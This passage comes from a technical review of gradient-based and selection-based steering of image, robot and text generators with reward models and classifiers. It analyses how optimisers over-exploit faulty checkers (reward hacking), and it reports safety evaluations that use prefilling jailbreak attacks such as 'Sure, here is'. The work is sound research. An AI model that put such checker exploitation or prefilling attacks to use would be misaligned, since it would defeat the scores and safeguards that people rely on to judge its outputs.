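The results with ImageReward, a learned checker, are less clear. For a split scene of a miner above and below ground, undamped guidance gave a single dramatic picture and damping kept the split. For an archaeologist brushing paper talismans, undamped guidance gave unnatural pictures or left out the brush, but so did the generator without guidance. Dandapanthula and Boffi judge that damping, with an eighth of the computation, did at least as well as using eight samples per step. They base this on example images and don't report how often requested content disappeared.

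Damping can't help when the good outputs are in a separate cluster. Suppose natural outputs form two equal clusters, and the score is 0 in the good one and −R in the bad one. The score is flat inside each cluster, so its gradient is zero and guidance leaves half the outputs in the bad cluster, however large R is. Exact tilting would put a fraction 1/(1 + e^(−sR)) of outputs in the good cluster, or 95% at sR = 3. Best-of-n reaches the good cluster with probability 1 − 2^(−n), or 94% with four drafts.

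Results were similar on FLUX.1, where a vision-language model scored whether a neon sign clearly read "ECLIPSE". Damping improved the score slightly, and choosing among several guided images improved it substantially. Dandapanthula and Boffi recommend using both together.

### Optimising the starting noise

Another approach changes only the generator's input noise, not its steps. In the example, suppose the generator turns two standard normal numbers, z₁ and z₂, into a = z₁ and b = 0.01z₂. The score is then z₁ + 0.1z₂, and a step of length 1 along its gradient moves a by 0.995 and b by about a tenth of its standard deviation. Exact tilting moves them in the same direction. This holds for any linear generator with normally distributed noise, because the gradient passes back through the generator and the resulting change passes forward through it, and together these multiply the gradient by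 Σ.

Real generators are far from linear, and an optimiser can run for any number of steps. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied how images change over 50 rounds of optimisation. Its main comparison was with direct noise optimisation (DNO), the 2024 method that estimates gradients for checkers that have none. DNO adjusts the noise at every step of generation and penalises noise that looks statistically unusual.

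The penalty did not keep the prompted content in the image. When DNO was given a prompt for a fly and steered by a learned aesthetic score, it produced a high-scoring image without a fly. When steered towards darkness, it produced an almost black picture without the white cat in the prompt. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the generator's sensitivity, since a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. Limiting the noise therefore does not prevent large changes in the image.

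Their own method, MIRA, instead penalises the change in the distribution of images. They cannot compute the KL divergence exactly, so they use a substitute built from the generator's estimates of the gradient of ln p. MIRA adds up the squared size of these estimates over all steps, weighted by each step's noise variance, once for the original noise and once for the adjusted noise. The penalty is the difference between the two totals, multiplied by a constant β. Two quite different images could have equal totals, so a small penalty does not prove that the image has stayed close to the original.

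Zhai and colleagues also used CMMD, a measure of the distance between two sets of images, to compare steered images with 900 ordinary ones from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator. The distance was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA, so MIRA's images were closer to the ordinary ones. People preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons. On SDXL, a larger generator, with different prompts and a different reward model, they preferred MIRA's in only 55.8%, so the advantage may depend on the setting. A high β kept images close to their prompts but also limited the reward.

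MIRA also provides some of the better evidence for gradient steering. Zhai and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between MIRA's images and those selected by best-of-50 sampling.

| Score used | Single animals | Two animals | Animal and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 62% | 62% | 55% |
| Brightness | 87% | 71% | 83% |
| Darkness | 90% | 92% | 93% |

These are the shares of comparisons that MIRA won. The large margins for brightness and darkness fit the coverage limit, since few ordinary drafts are very bright or very dark. But GPT-4o's instructions were to weigh the reward along with realism and faithfulness to the prompt, so a method could gain an advantage just by making darker pictures. The margin was small on the aesthetic score, where ordinary drafts are already competitive. MIRA's share on that score fell to 53% when both methods had the same running time, and MIRA used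 9.0 gigabytes of memory against 2.6 for best-of-50. Regularised steering therefore seems most useful for properties that selection rarely finds.

DNO still failed without a gradient from the checker. Zhai and colleagues used it to minimise JPEG file size, which has no usable derivative. For a blue pig and a yellow rabbit, DNO reduced the file size by making the picture almost blank. A version of MIRA that learns from comparisons between pairs of images kept the animals recognisable.

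### Searching only the coarse structure

Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Evolution Search*, restrict the search itself. They separate the starting noise into coarse patterns, which vary slowly across the picture, and fine ones. Their theory predicts that the effect of a change in the noise on the final image falls with its frequency f as

f^(−β/2)

where β describes how quickly the variation in natural images fades at finer scales. (It is unrelated to MIRA's penalty.) They measured β at about 1.29 for SDXL's internal representation of a picture. At that value, a pattern eight times finer has about a quarter of the effect.

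The SES method freezes the fine patterns and searches only the coarse ones, which leaves only one number in every 256 adjustable. It draws ten candidates from a bell curve, generates and scores their images, moves the curve towards the five best so far, and repeats. It never uses gradients. After 200 images on SDXL, the average aesthetic score was 6.55, compared with 6.35 for best-of-200 and 5.22 without search. In a separate test, searching all frequencies instead of only the coarse ones lowered the score from 6.49 to 5.96.

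Ye and colleagues argue that freezing the fine patterns also prevents exploitation. They say reward models are too sensitive to fine texture that people barely notice, much as the checker in the example is too sensitive to b, and that gradient methods exploit this. They show several DNO runs on SDXL in which PickScore, a predictor of human preference, rose over 30 steps, in one case from 21.8 to 25.1, while unnatural textures spread across the image.

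The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. If fine patterns in the noise have so little effect on the image, they also receive little of the reward model's gradient, so the reward model would have to be very sensitive to texture for DNO to end up in those patterns. The comparison with DNO consists of example images and their PickScores. Ye and colleagues also scored SES's images with reward models that had not guided the search, and SES generally beat the main baselines on those too, which is useful evidence that its gains are real. But the main baselines didn't include DNO, so the test can't show whether gradient-based search carries over to other reward models less well than gradient-free search.

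### Value gradients for robot actions

In robot control, researchers can measure directly how far a steered output is from natural data, because they have the recorded actions. They can also check whether the robot completes its task, which serves as the true norm. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does both in simulated manipulation tasks such as arranging cubes and solving puzzles. The generator imitates recorded behaviour and turns noise into a sequence of five actions. The checker is a critic, a network that estimates how much reward the robot will eventually collect after a given sequence.

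The critic was trained only on finished actions, so steering during generation requires choosing where to compute its gradient. Zhou and colleagues compared three options.

The simplest method is to give the critic the half-finished, noisy action. In a one-dimensional illustration where the critic's formula was exactly right, this still led to the wrong action at every steering strength tested. The remaining generation steps will still move a noisy action, so the direction from its current position to the best action is not the correction that will get it there.

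Backpropagating through the rest of the generation is correct in principle, because it scores the action that will actually result. But the gradients proved unstable, and a slight change in the noisy action could greatly change their direction.

Zhou and colleagues' own method, QGF, estimates the finished action in one large step:

â = a_t + (1 − t) · velocity

QGF adds the critic's gradient at â to the velocity, which is the generator's current direction of travel. It does not pass the gradient back through the generator.

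Across 20 tasks, the gradient at noisy actions raised the critic's value more than any other method, including best-of-N. Yet the robots it steered performed poorly, and its actions were further from the recorded ones than those of any other gradient method. This is the clearest case so far of steering that scores well on the checker but poorly on the true norm, and that also leaves the data. The exception to the poor performance was the easiest of five harder environments in a second experiment, where the method outperformed QGF.

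QGF came close to best-of-N on the critic's value, and its gains led to more completed tasks. It outperformed best-of-4, while best-of-16 did about as well as QGF or slightly better but used far more compute. Choosing the best of four QGF samples matched best-of-16. Here a well-placed gradient achieved roughly the same result as selection with less compute.

QGF's success is surprising given the example with a and b, because QGF omits the backward pass that shrinks the push on b. Applied to that example in small steps with a guidance weight of 1, QGF would move a by 1.2 standard deviations and b by 53. The robot data presumably had no direction in which actions varied so little and the critic was so steep. Zhou and colleagues found that including the backward pass made results worse, but that results recovered when they kept its rotation of the gradient and removed its stretching. The stretching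 seems to cause the instability, but it also shrinks the push on b, so a developer with a different critic would need to check which effect matters more.

The guidance weight still needs a limit. Raising it improved performance on most tasks up to a point. Beyond that point, the actions left the range of the recordings and performance fell. On some tasks, critics trained on half or a quarter of the recordings steered noticeably worse, but cutting the generator's training data by the same amount made little difference.

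## Energy-based decoding of text

Gradients can't adjust text directly because text is discrete. Energy-based decoding therefore represents the draft as continuous numbers, uses gradients to adjust them, and converts the result back into words. The conversion can undo much of the improvement.

### Energy, soft tokens and Langevin steps

Energy-based methods combine the generator and the checker into one number, the energy of a reply:

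E(y) = −ln p(y | x) − α · r(x, y)

Here r is the reward model's score and α is the steering strength, corresponding to c and s in the earlier formulas. A reply has low energy if the generator gives it a high probability and the reward model gives it a high score. Because exp(−E) equals p · exp(αr), sampling replies in proportion to exp(−E) is the same as sampling from the tilted distribution.

In their paper on SEA, Yuan and colleagues leave out both minus signs but still subtract the gradient, which would lower the reward. Rewards rose in their experiments, so the mistake is probably only in the notation.

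To differentiate the energy, the system replaces each word with a soft token, a list of logits z with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into positive weights that add up to one, such as 0.6 for "may" and 0.4 for "should". A language model normally looks up each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. For a soft token, the system instead supplies the weighted average of the embeddings. This average changes smoothly with the logits, so the energy has a derivative with respect to every logit at every position.

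The system can divide the logits by a temperature τ before the softmax, and a low temperature makes the average closer to a single real word. For two words whose logits differ by 1, the leading word has a weight of 0.73 at τ = 1 and 0.99995 at τ = 0.1. But the derivative of that weight is about 430 times smaller at τ = 0.1, which leaves almost no gradient for steering.

The usual update is a Langevin step, a small move down the energy gradient plus random noise:

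z ← z − η · (gradient of E) + √(2η) · ξ

Here η is the step size and ξ is a fresh random number from a standard normal distribution. Substituting the energy gives a push of η × (gradient of ln p + α × gradient of r), the same sum as before. Suppose η = 0.1, α = 1, and for one logit the generator's gradient is −0.5 and the reward's is 2. The push is 0.15, while the noise typically moves the logit up or down by about 0.45. Each step is mostly noise, but over many steps the push accumulates while the noise partly cancels.

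The guarantee that enough small steps will sample from the tilted distribution covers only blends of words here, and the user needs a sentence.

### Why a high-scoring blend can become a bad sentence

Suppose a draft contains "you should ___ the tablet", and the soft token in the gap blends "skip" with weight a and "double" with weight b. Both words give treatment advice, and the checker correctly scores each of them 0. But its score for blends happens to be 4ab. Training did not correct this because the training texts contained only whole words. Steering raises the score by evening out the weights until the blend is half and half and scores 1. Converting the blend back to a single word picks the one with the slightly larger weight, and the score falls to 0.

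With the straight-through estimator, the checker receives the whole word "skip" and returns the correct score of 0. But the backward pass still uses the blend. The slope of 4ab at a = 1, b = 0 is 4 in the direction of "double", so the gradient implies that swapping "skip" for "double" would raise the score by 4, when the score would actually stay at 0. The gradient can therefore still point in a false direction even when the score is correct.

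Converting soft tokens to text can also produce wrong phrases, because the simplest method picks the highest-weighted word at each position separately. Suppose the generator could write either "blood pressure" or "heart rate". If the soft tokens slightly favour "blood" at the first position and "rate" at the second, the method produces "blood rate", which is wrong even though each word is a reasonable choice on its own.

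### COLD and MuCoLa

Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, introduced Langevin steps for text generation. Their fluency term compares each soft token's weights with the probabilities that the generator predicts from the preceding soft tokens:

sum over words of p(word) · ln(weight of word)

This sum is largest when the weights equal the probabilities. If the generator assigns "blood" and "heart" a probability of one half each, the soft token that scores as most fluent is an even blend of the two. The term keeps the weights close to the generator's predictions but does not push them toward a single word. The generator then has to predict the next token from a blended word, a kind of input its training never included.

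COLD uses the generator to keep the text readable when converting soft weights into words. At each position, the generator lists the k most likely next words, given the words already chosen, and COLD picks the one with the largest soft weight. After "blood", the list would probably include "pressure" and leave out "rate". The sentence reads better, but its words may differ from those the steering favoured.

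COLD is also not a true sampler. At a step size of 0.1, Langevin noise should have a standard deviation of about 0.45 throughout, but Qin and colleagues typically start with noise of 1 and reduce it to 0.01 for the last 500 of 2,000 steps, so the end of the run is close to plain optimisation. Because they then draw several outputs and select one, even this early gradient method relied partly on selection.

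One test of COLD used GPT2-XL, a generator with 1.5 billion parameters, to write sentences containing given keywords. COLD included 94.5% of the keywords, compared with 91.0% for NeuroLogic, a search method designed for the task. But COLD's text was less fluent, with human raters giving it 2.07 out of 3 for fluency and NeuroLogic 2.53. COLD's text also had a perplexity of 55, compared with 29 for NeuroLogic, meaning that each word was about as hard for a language model to predict as a choice among 55 equally likely words.

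In another task, COLD generated the missing middle sentence of a story by combining several constraints. Removing any one of three constraints raised the grammar rating from 4.17 to between 4.35 and 4.61 out of 5, but made the story slightly less coherent. Each added term pulls the soft sequence away from what the generator would produce, even when none of them is a faulty learned checker.

MuCoLa, from *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (2022), steers embeddings instead of logits. An embedding has perhaps a thousand numbers, whereas a list of logits has tens of thousands. After each step, MuCoLa replaces every resulting embedding with that of the nearest real word, so the draft never remains a mixture of words. But a step that covers less than half the distance to the nearest other word always returns to the word it started from. Steps therefore have to be large to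 change a word, and gradients are least reliable over large steps.

*Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) points out that the replacement also breaks the sampling guarantee, so MuCoLa doesn't draw from its intended distribution. The standard repair, a Metropolis–Hastings correction, rejects some moves after comparing the probability of each move with that of its reverse. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) found this infeasible for MuCoLa because it requires an integral over a very high-dimensional region. The paper develops other samplers that have the guarantee. Both criticisms concern whether the method samples from its target distribution, but even an exact sampler would still return text that the checker wrongly passes.

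### SEA

SEA, which Yuan and colleagues published in May 2025, builds on COLD and uses a reward model trained on human preferences as the checker. It starts from the generator's own reply and adjusts all positions together, usually from four starting points at once. It restricts each position to the generator's most likely words. Afterward, the generator rewrites the decoded text to remove repetition and complete unfinished sentences.

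The steering in SEA's safety test is strong, because the reward has ten times the weight of the generator's log-probability. Under exact tilting, a reply that scored one point higher than another would gain a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, in relative probability. Best-of-64 can raise a reply's probability by at most a factor of 64. SEA also uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradient for each logit separately, so its steps aren't true Langevin steps and aren't guaranteed to reach the tilted distribution.

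The test used 520 harmful requests, and a classifier separate from the reward model judged the replies. With a Llama base model of 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions but not trained on preferences, 66.0% of ordinary replies were harmful. Best-of-64 reduced this to 43.9% and SEA to 5.6%. SEA's advantage over best-of-64 was smaller on a model with 8 billion parameters, where the rates were 14.4% for ordinary replies, 8.9% with best-of-64 and 3.9% with SEA.

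Yuan and colleagues also removed parts of SEA one at a time on the smaller model.

| Version of SEA | Harmful replies, four starting points | Harmful replies, one starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5.6% | 13.7% |
| Without the reward term | 19.6% | 31.2% |
| Without the generator's term | 12.7% | 25.4% |
| Without noise | 6.7% | 17.3% |

Without the reward term, SEA has no reward gradient, yet it still did much better than best-of-64. Yuan and colleagues credit the random exploration of the Langevin steps. The final rewriting may also have helped, and their description of best-of-64 includes no such step. The drop from 19.6% without the reward term to 5.6% with it is therefore a better measure of the gradient's contribution than the gap between 43.9% for best-of-64 and 5.6% for full SEA, and it is still substantial. The generator's term matters too, because removing it more than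 doubled the rate with four starting points.

About a third of ordinary replies were safe. If that chance had been the same for every request, a set of 64 drafts would almost always have included a safe one. Best-of-64 therefore did poorly either because safe replies were extremely rare for many of the requests or because the reward model ranked harmful drafts above safe ones. Going from 32 to 64 drafts raised the average reward but left the harmful rate about the same, which suggests that misranking played some part.

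Part of the effect in the mathematics results seems to come from the baseline, so they may be weaker evidence against selection than they appear. These tests used an instruction-tuned Llama model of the same size and 200 problems from each of two sets.

| Method | MATH: average reward | MATH: accuracy | GSM8K: average reward | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reply | 6.19 | 27.5% | −1.44 | 32.0% |
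| Best-of-8 | 4.84 | 19.5% | −1.22 | 42.5% |
| Best-of-64 | 7.41 | 16.0% | 1.78 | 57.0% |
| SEA | 10.83 | 32.0% | 7.28 | 58.0% |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, best-of-64 raised the reward but lowered accuracy from 27.5% to 16.0%. Best-of-8, however, had a lower reward than a single ordinary reply. Picking the highest-scoring of eight drafts can't lower the expected reward if the drafts and ordinary replies come from the same distribution, so the ordinary replies were probably generated with different settings. Comparing best-of-8 with best-of-64 avoids this problem. The reward rose by 2.57 between them and accuracy fell by seven problems out of 200, which is consistent with over-optimisation but could easily be chance.

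On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, SEA's reward was 5.5 points higher than best-of-64's, but SEA solved only two more problems. Most of the extra reward evidently had little to do with correct answers. Since accuracy did not fall, this is a mild form of exploitation of the reward.

### The reward-hacking test for SEA

Yuan and colleagues tested for reward hacking by comparing each method's win rate, as judged by three outside language models, with how far the method had shifted the generator's output, measured by KL divergence. SEA's win rates were between 90% and 93%, and those of best-of-256 were between 71% and 76%. The reported KL divergence was 3.91 nats for SEA, 3.86 for best-of-128 and 4.55 for best-of-256. Yuan and colleagues conclude that SEA is no more prone to reward hacking than best-of-N.

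The win rates are good evidence that the finished replies were better, since none of the judges had guided the steering. The KL comparison is much weaker evidence. All five figures for best-of-N match ln N − (N − 1)/N to two decimal places, so they are values of the upper bound, not measurements. SEA's figure can't come from that formula, and Yuan and colleagues don't explain how they obtained it. In an example elsewhere in the paper, the divergence reaches about 5 nats for most of the roughly 50 tokens and nearly 8 for later ones, which would total more than 200 nats over the reply. SEA's figure of 3.91 may be an average per token, in which case SEA moved the generator far more than best-of-128 did.

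Even a correct KL figure would not be conclusive, because Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different methods. The judges also read the text after the generator had rewritten it, so their judgments reflect both steering and rewriting. Some damage remained after the rewriting. For example, SEA's answer to a question about what CERN did in 2012 described the Higgs boson as "the fundamental particle predicted but the Standard Model of particle physics".

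SEA has an advantage over best-of-N selection against prefilling attacks, in which the attacker supplies the first words of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is", and the generator continues from there. Best-of-N draws all its drafts as continuations of the attacker's words. SEA raises the probability of words such as "However" at every position, and its failure rate stayed stable as the attacker supplied more words.

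### GGRO: real words at uncertain positions

Lin and Zhang's method, GGRO (June 2026), uses the gradient to propose single words, which avoids most of the conversion problem. The generator writes normally until the entropy of its next-word distribution (the average of −ln p over the possible next words) passes a threshold. For safety and helpfulness, the threshold is 1.5 nats, about the uncertainty of an even choice among four or five words.

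GGRO divides the reply into segments at these uncertain positions. It writes a segment, computes the reward's gradient for the segment's first word and replaces that word with the one that should raise the reward most according to the gradient. The generator then rewrites the segment starting from the new word. GGRO produces up to eight versions of the segment, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the best.

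To choose the word, GGRO takes gⱼ, the derivative of the reward with respect to the entry for word j, and picks the word with the highest probability under

p(j) ∝ exp(gⱼ) for every word except the current one

The printed formula has a minus sign in front of the gradient, which would favour words that lower the reward. The sign should be positive, because Lin and Zhang's derivation starts from a distribution that increases with the quantity to be maximised.

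The formula also gives the current word an exponent of 0 instead of its own gradient. If the current word has g = 0.5 and another has g = 0.2, a swap should lower the reward by about 0.3, yet the formula ranks the other word higher. The scoring step limits the damage because GGRO can reject the new segment in favour of an earlier version. The reward model never has to score a blend, and the generator writes everything after the proposed word.

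Lin and Zhang compared the methods on an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The safety test combined harmful requests with a prefilling attack, and Llama Guard 3 judged the replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated helpfulness out of 10.

| Method | Unsafe replies under attack | Benign queries refused | Helpfulness | ARC-Challenge accuracy | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
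| Unsteered | 54.0% | 6.0% | 8.03 | 84.0% | 44.1% |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 8.67 | 92.8% | 52.5% |
| SEA | 42.2% | 2.0% | 7.34 | 87.8% | 49.9% |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 3.6% | 8.75 | 94.3% | 54.0% |

SEA made the replies less helpful than no steering did. Lin and Zhang attribute this to incoherent text and to SEA's dependence on the generator to repair it. Helpfulness fell further with a weaker generator and reward model of 3 billion parameters each. In that setup, SEA also cut accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, from 39.5% to 30.7%. These results come from a rival group, and Yuan and colleagues found gains on weaker models with their own settings and tasks. Still, we would expect lower helpfulness if strong steering of every position makes the text worse.

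GGRO's clearest advantage was in safety. Its rate of unsafe replies was about 8 percentage points lower than best-of-64's, a gap far larger than the variation between repeated runs. On Qwen3-8B, from a different model family, the gap was smaller, with rates of 11% for GGRO and 14% for best-of-64. The two methods were nearly tied on helpfulness, with Gemini preferring GGRO's replies in 45.3% of direct comparisons and best-of-64's in 44.7%.

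GGRO refused nine of 250 benign queries, compared with one for best-of-64, but it still refused fewer than the unsteered generator. Many of the extra refusals involved private details of fictional characters, such as Minnie Mouse's home address. Lin and Zhang consider the extra refusals acceptable given the safety gain, which seems reasonable if attacks are common. Best-of-64 might be the better choice for a service with few attackers.

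### Gradient or selection?

Lin and Zhang argue that GGRO is also harder to exploit. On MMLU-Pro, they increased the number of drafts for best-of-N from 2 to 48 and the number of versions per segment for GGRO from 1 to 8. Best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing, whereas GGRO's accuracy rose throughout and its reward levelled off. They suggest that because GGRO chooses from fewer than ten candidates, it avoids the extremely high scores where the reward model's errors matter most.

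Under that explanation, the result is due as much to weak selection as to the gradient, and the experiment can't separate the two. GGRO differs from best-of-N in using a gradient, in selecting segments instead of whole replies, and in the number of candidates. The work on limiting N suggests that best-of-N with fewer drafts might have avoided the fall just as well.

Having fewer than ten candidates per segment doesn't guarantee weak selection overall, because selection accumulates across segments. Choosing the best of eight independent samples can add as much as 1.20 nats of KL divergence, and GGRO makes such a choice for every segment. In the safety test, about one token in ten was a gradient-chosen word, so a 256-token reply would have around 25 segments. Even without the gradient, the ceiling for the whole reply would be about 30 nats, compared with 3.17 for best-of-64, though the real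 figure may be much lower.

Lin and Zhang ran a better test in a single setting, keeping the selection but removing the gradient. The generator sampled the alternative segments, and the reward model chose among them as before.

| Version of GGRO | Unsafe replies under attack | ARC-Challenge accuracy | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 26.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% |
| Segment selection without the gradient | 38.0% | 93.0% | 52.9% |
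| Word drawn at random from the gradient's distribution | 29.7% | 89.0% | 53.3% |

The gradient reduced unsafe replies by 12 percentage points with the same kind of selection. Because Llama Guard was not used for steering, the reduction is good evidence that the gradient improved compliance and didn't just raise the score. The result also fits the coverage limit, since refusals are rare once the attacker has written the opening words.

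On MMLU-Pro, the gradient added 1.1 percentage points, or about two questions in 210. Segment selection without the gradient scored 52.9%, close to best-of-64's 52.5% in the main test. The evidence that the gradient resists exploitation is therefore weak on the benchmark where best-of-N's accuracy fell. Repeating the whole accuracy curve without the gradient would show whether segment selection alone prevents the fall.

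The last row shows that individual gradients can be unreliable. Drawing the word at random from the gradient's distribution, instead of taking the top word, lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge to 89.0%, which is worse than using no gradient. Lin and Zhang report that this version often inserted incoherent words. GGRO's good results depend on using a noisy gradient sparingly and then checking its proposals with an ordinary query.

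### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions and fills in a few at a time, usually those where its predictions are most certain. At every step it predicts a distribution over words for each remaining mask. These distributions are already soft tokens, so a system can steer them before the model fills in those positions.

*Test-Time Anchoring for Discrete Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) does this with the straight-through estimator. Its method, APS, takes three gradient steps on the logits at each of 128 denoising steps. In *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026), Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues describe two errors such methods have to balance. If the reward model is given a blended embedding, the blend may be far from every real word, which makes the model's output unreliable. Giving it a sampled real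 word instead avoids this, but the word may be far from the blend, and its gradient is then wrong for the distribution being steered.

Their method, EntRGi, gives the reward model a mixture of both:

input = (1 − w) · blend + w · sampled word, where w = entropy / ln K

K is the size of the vocabulary, and log K is about 11. The formula is meant to favor the blend where the generator is confident and the real word where it is uncertain. But an even choice between two words has an entropy of only 0.69, which gives w = 0.06, so in the "skip" and "double" example the reward model would still receive an input that was 94% blend. The formula protects much better against blends of thousands of words than against blends of two.

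Tejaswi and colleagues tested EntRGi on Dream, a diffusion language model with 7 billion parameters. For both EntRGi and best-of-N, they generated four replies per prompt and took the one with the highest reward. They used LMUnit, a separate and much larger model, to judge quality. These are the results at a sampling temperature of 0.7.

| Prompts | Reward, best-of-4 | Reward, EntRGi | Judge, best-of-4 | Judge, EntRGi |
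|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench-2 | 2.99 | 3.91 | 4.15 | 4.25 |
| JudgeBench | 1.65 | 2.44 | 3.91 | 3.98 |
| RM-Bench | 5.11 | 5.70 | 4.02 | 4.04 |

EntRGi improved both measures on all three sets, although the gain in the judge's score on RM-Bench was within the margin of error. Each method produced the same number of replies, but EntRGi needed more computation because it also runs backward passes at every step. Its advantage looked much larger at a temperature of 0.1, where the judge's score on RewardBench-2 rose from 3.74 with best-of-4 to 4.22 with EntRGi. Ordinary drafts vary little at that temperature, so best-of-4 was choosing among nearly identical replies. Raising the temperature to 0.7 increased the best-of-4 score to 4.15 without any gradients.

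Tejaswi and colleagues found that too much steering made the replies worse. As they increased the number of gradient steps per denoising step, reward and judged quality rose together at first, up to three or four steps on two of the sets. Beyond four, the judge's score fell sharply. On RewardBench-2 the reward was still rising at five steps, so gradient steering of text, like best-of-N, can raise the reward while quality falls. Increasing the reward model's size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters raised EntRGi's average judge score from 4.04 to 4.12.

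Another design applies the gradient to a plan for the text instead of to the words. In *Stop-Think-AutoRegress*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) train a model that pauses after the prompt and uses diffusion to produce the plan, a list of 768 numbers representing the meaning of the text to come. A small classifier, trained on noisy plans, steers the plan as in image generation. The model then writes the words as usual, with the finished plan as extra input. Because no blend has to be converted into a sentence, the text can stay grammatical even when steering has changed the plan a lot.

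Lovelace and colleagues steered away from toxic language and judged the results with Perspective API, a separate toxicity scorer. At the same level of toxicity, their text was more fluent than text from DExperts, which steers with specially trained language models. When they steered towards negative sentiment, almost none of the text was positive, and its perplexity was still lower than that of ordinary GPT-2 Large. They didn't compare their method with best-of-N. The method also needs a purpose-built generator, which GGRO does not.

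The closest comparison of gradients with queries in discrete diffusion comes from proteins, whose sequences are strings of tokens, like text. Dou and colleagues steered the same generator with the same stability predictor, once using its gradient and once using only its scores. They then measured stability with a held-out predictor and used a folding model to check whether each sequence would still fold into the required shape. With the gradient, 97.9% of the sequences passed the stability test, compared with 75.6% with queries alone. But only 84.3% kept the required shape, compared with 92.4% with queries alone and 90.9% without steering.

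The gradient version still had more sequences that passed both tests, 82.4% against 69.8%. It did worse on a property that the steering predictor didn't measure, much as steered text loses fluency. But when Dou and colleagues designed small molecules to match six target properties, the query version came closer to the target on all six, so the exact gradient doesn't guarantee better results even with the same generator and checker.

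## Steering hidden states with a safety classifier

Energy-based decoding has to convert adjusted numbers back into words. A system can avoid this step by adjusting the generator's hidden states, which are already lists of numbers, and letting the generator choose each word as usual. But the later layers then receive states that ordinary text might never produce, and a state that passes a safety classifier can still lead to an unsafe sentence.

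### Fixed directions, triggers and gradients

The simplest method adds a fixed steering vector to the hidden state. Researchers can compute this vector by subtracting the average hidden state in unsafe replies from the average in safe ones. A variant called directional ablation instead removes the part of the state that lies along that vector. Conditional steering uses a classifier to decide when to intervene, but the intervention is still fixed. In gradient steering, the classifier also supplies the direction, which can differ from token to token.

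For example, suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers and the classifier's score is 1 − h₁² − h₂². States that score zero or more are safe, so the safe region is a circle of radius 1. The state (2, 0) scores −3, and a fixed step of (−1, 0) brings it to the edge of the circle. The state (0, 2) also scores −3, but the same step takes it to (−1, 2), where the score is −4. Using the classifier as a trigger for the step protects safe states such as (−0.5, 0), which the step would push out of the circle, but it doesn't help at (0, 2), because the classifier flags both unsafe states. The gradient is (−4, 0) at the first unsafe state and (0, −4) at the second, so it points towards the centre from both.

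### PPLM

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) describes PPLM, an early version of gradient steering, and applies it to GPT-2, a generator with 345 million parameters. A single-layer classifier takes the average of the generator's hidden states and returns the probability that the text has some attribute, such as positive sentiment. PPLM changes the generator's stored keys and values, the numbers it uses to refer back to earlier text.

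PPLM works one token at a time. The generator predicts a distribution over next tokens, and PPLM feeds the corresponding soft token to the classifier. PPLM then moves the generator's stored hidden states a small step along the gradient of the attribute's log-probability, and repeats this three to ten times. The generator recomputes the distribution from the changed states, and PPLM samples the next token from it.

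Dathathri and colleagues warn that steering without a check on fluency soon leads to "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", so PPLM has two safeguards. The first is a KL term. Each update also tries to reduce the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-word distributions, with a weight of 0.01. The second safeguard, fusion, mixes the two distributions before PPLM draws the word:

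final probability ∝ (steered probability)^γ × (unsteered probability)^(1−γ)

They found that γ between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. Before normalisation, fusion keeps a fraction γ of the change that steering makes to each word's log-probability, so at these values it offers little protection against large changes. If steering raises a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.5, the word has a weight of 0.27 at γ = 0.9.

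The safeguards failed when Dathathri and colleagues raised the step size. In one test, the checker was a list of science words, and its score was the total probability of writing one of them next. At the usual step size of 0.01, GPT-2 wrote readable text about potatoes and health. At 0.05 it began to repeat the word "experiment", and at 0.1 it wrote almost nothing else. Repeating a listed word is an easy way to raise the score, so this is a plain case of adversarial exploitation. Limiting the updates to the first 20 tokens greatly reduced the repetition.

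For detoxification, the classifier was trained on a public set of toxic comments, and four volunteers judged the output. On adversarial prompts, steering cut the share of toxic continuations from 63.6% to 4.6%. On three ordinary prompts that named ethnic or religious groups, the share fell from 10% to 6% on one and from 12% to 4% on another, but rose from 8% to 10% on the third.

Dathathri and colleagues had people rate fluency from 1 to 5 when they steered for topic and sentiment, but they did not report fluency for the detoxified text. The topic and sentiment tests also included a query-only version, which generated batches of ten samples, discarded repetitive ones and kept those with the highest scores from the same checker.

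| Method | On topic | Fluency, topic test | Right sentiment | Fluency, sentiment test | Perplexity, sentiment test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| Selection only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 | 44.6 |
| Gradient only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 | 41.8 |
| Gradient and selection | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 | 46.6 |

In the sentiment test, selection did slightly better than the gradient and didn't reduce fluency, while the gradient made the text clearly less fluent. In the topic test, selection barely helped, while the gradient roughly quadrupled the success rate. The coverage limit probably explains much of this difference, since GPT-2 often writes something negative without steering but rarely writes about a given topic such as space or religion. Combining the two methods gave the highest success rate in both tests and recovered about two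 thirds of the fluency that the gradient had lost in the sentiment test.

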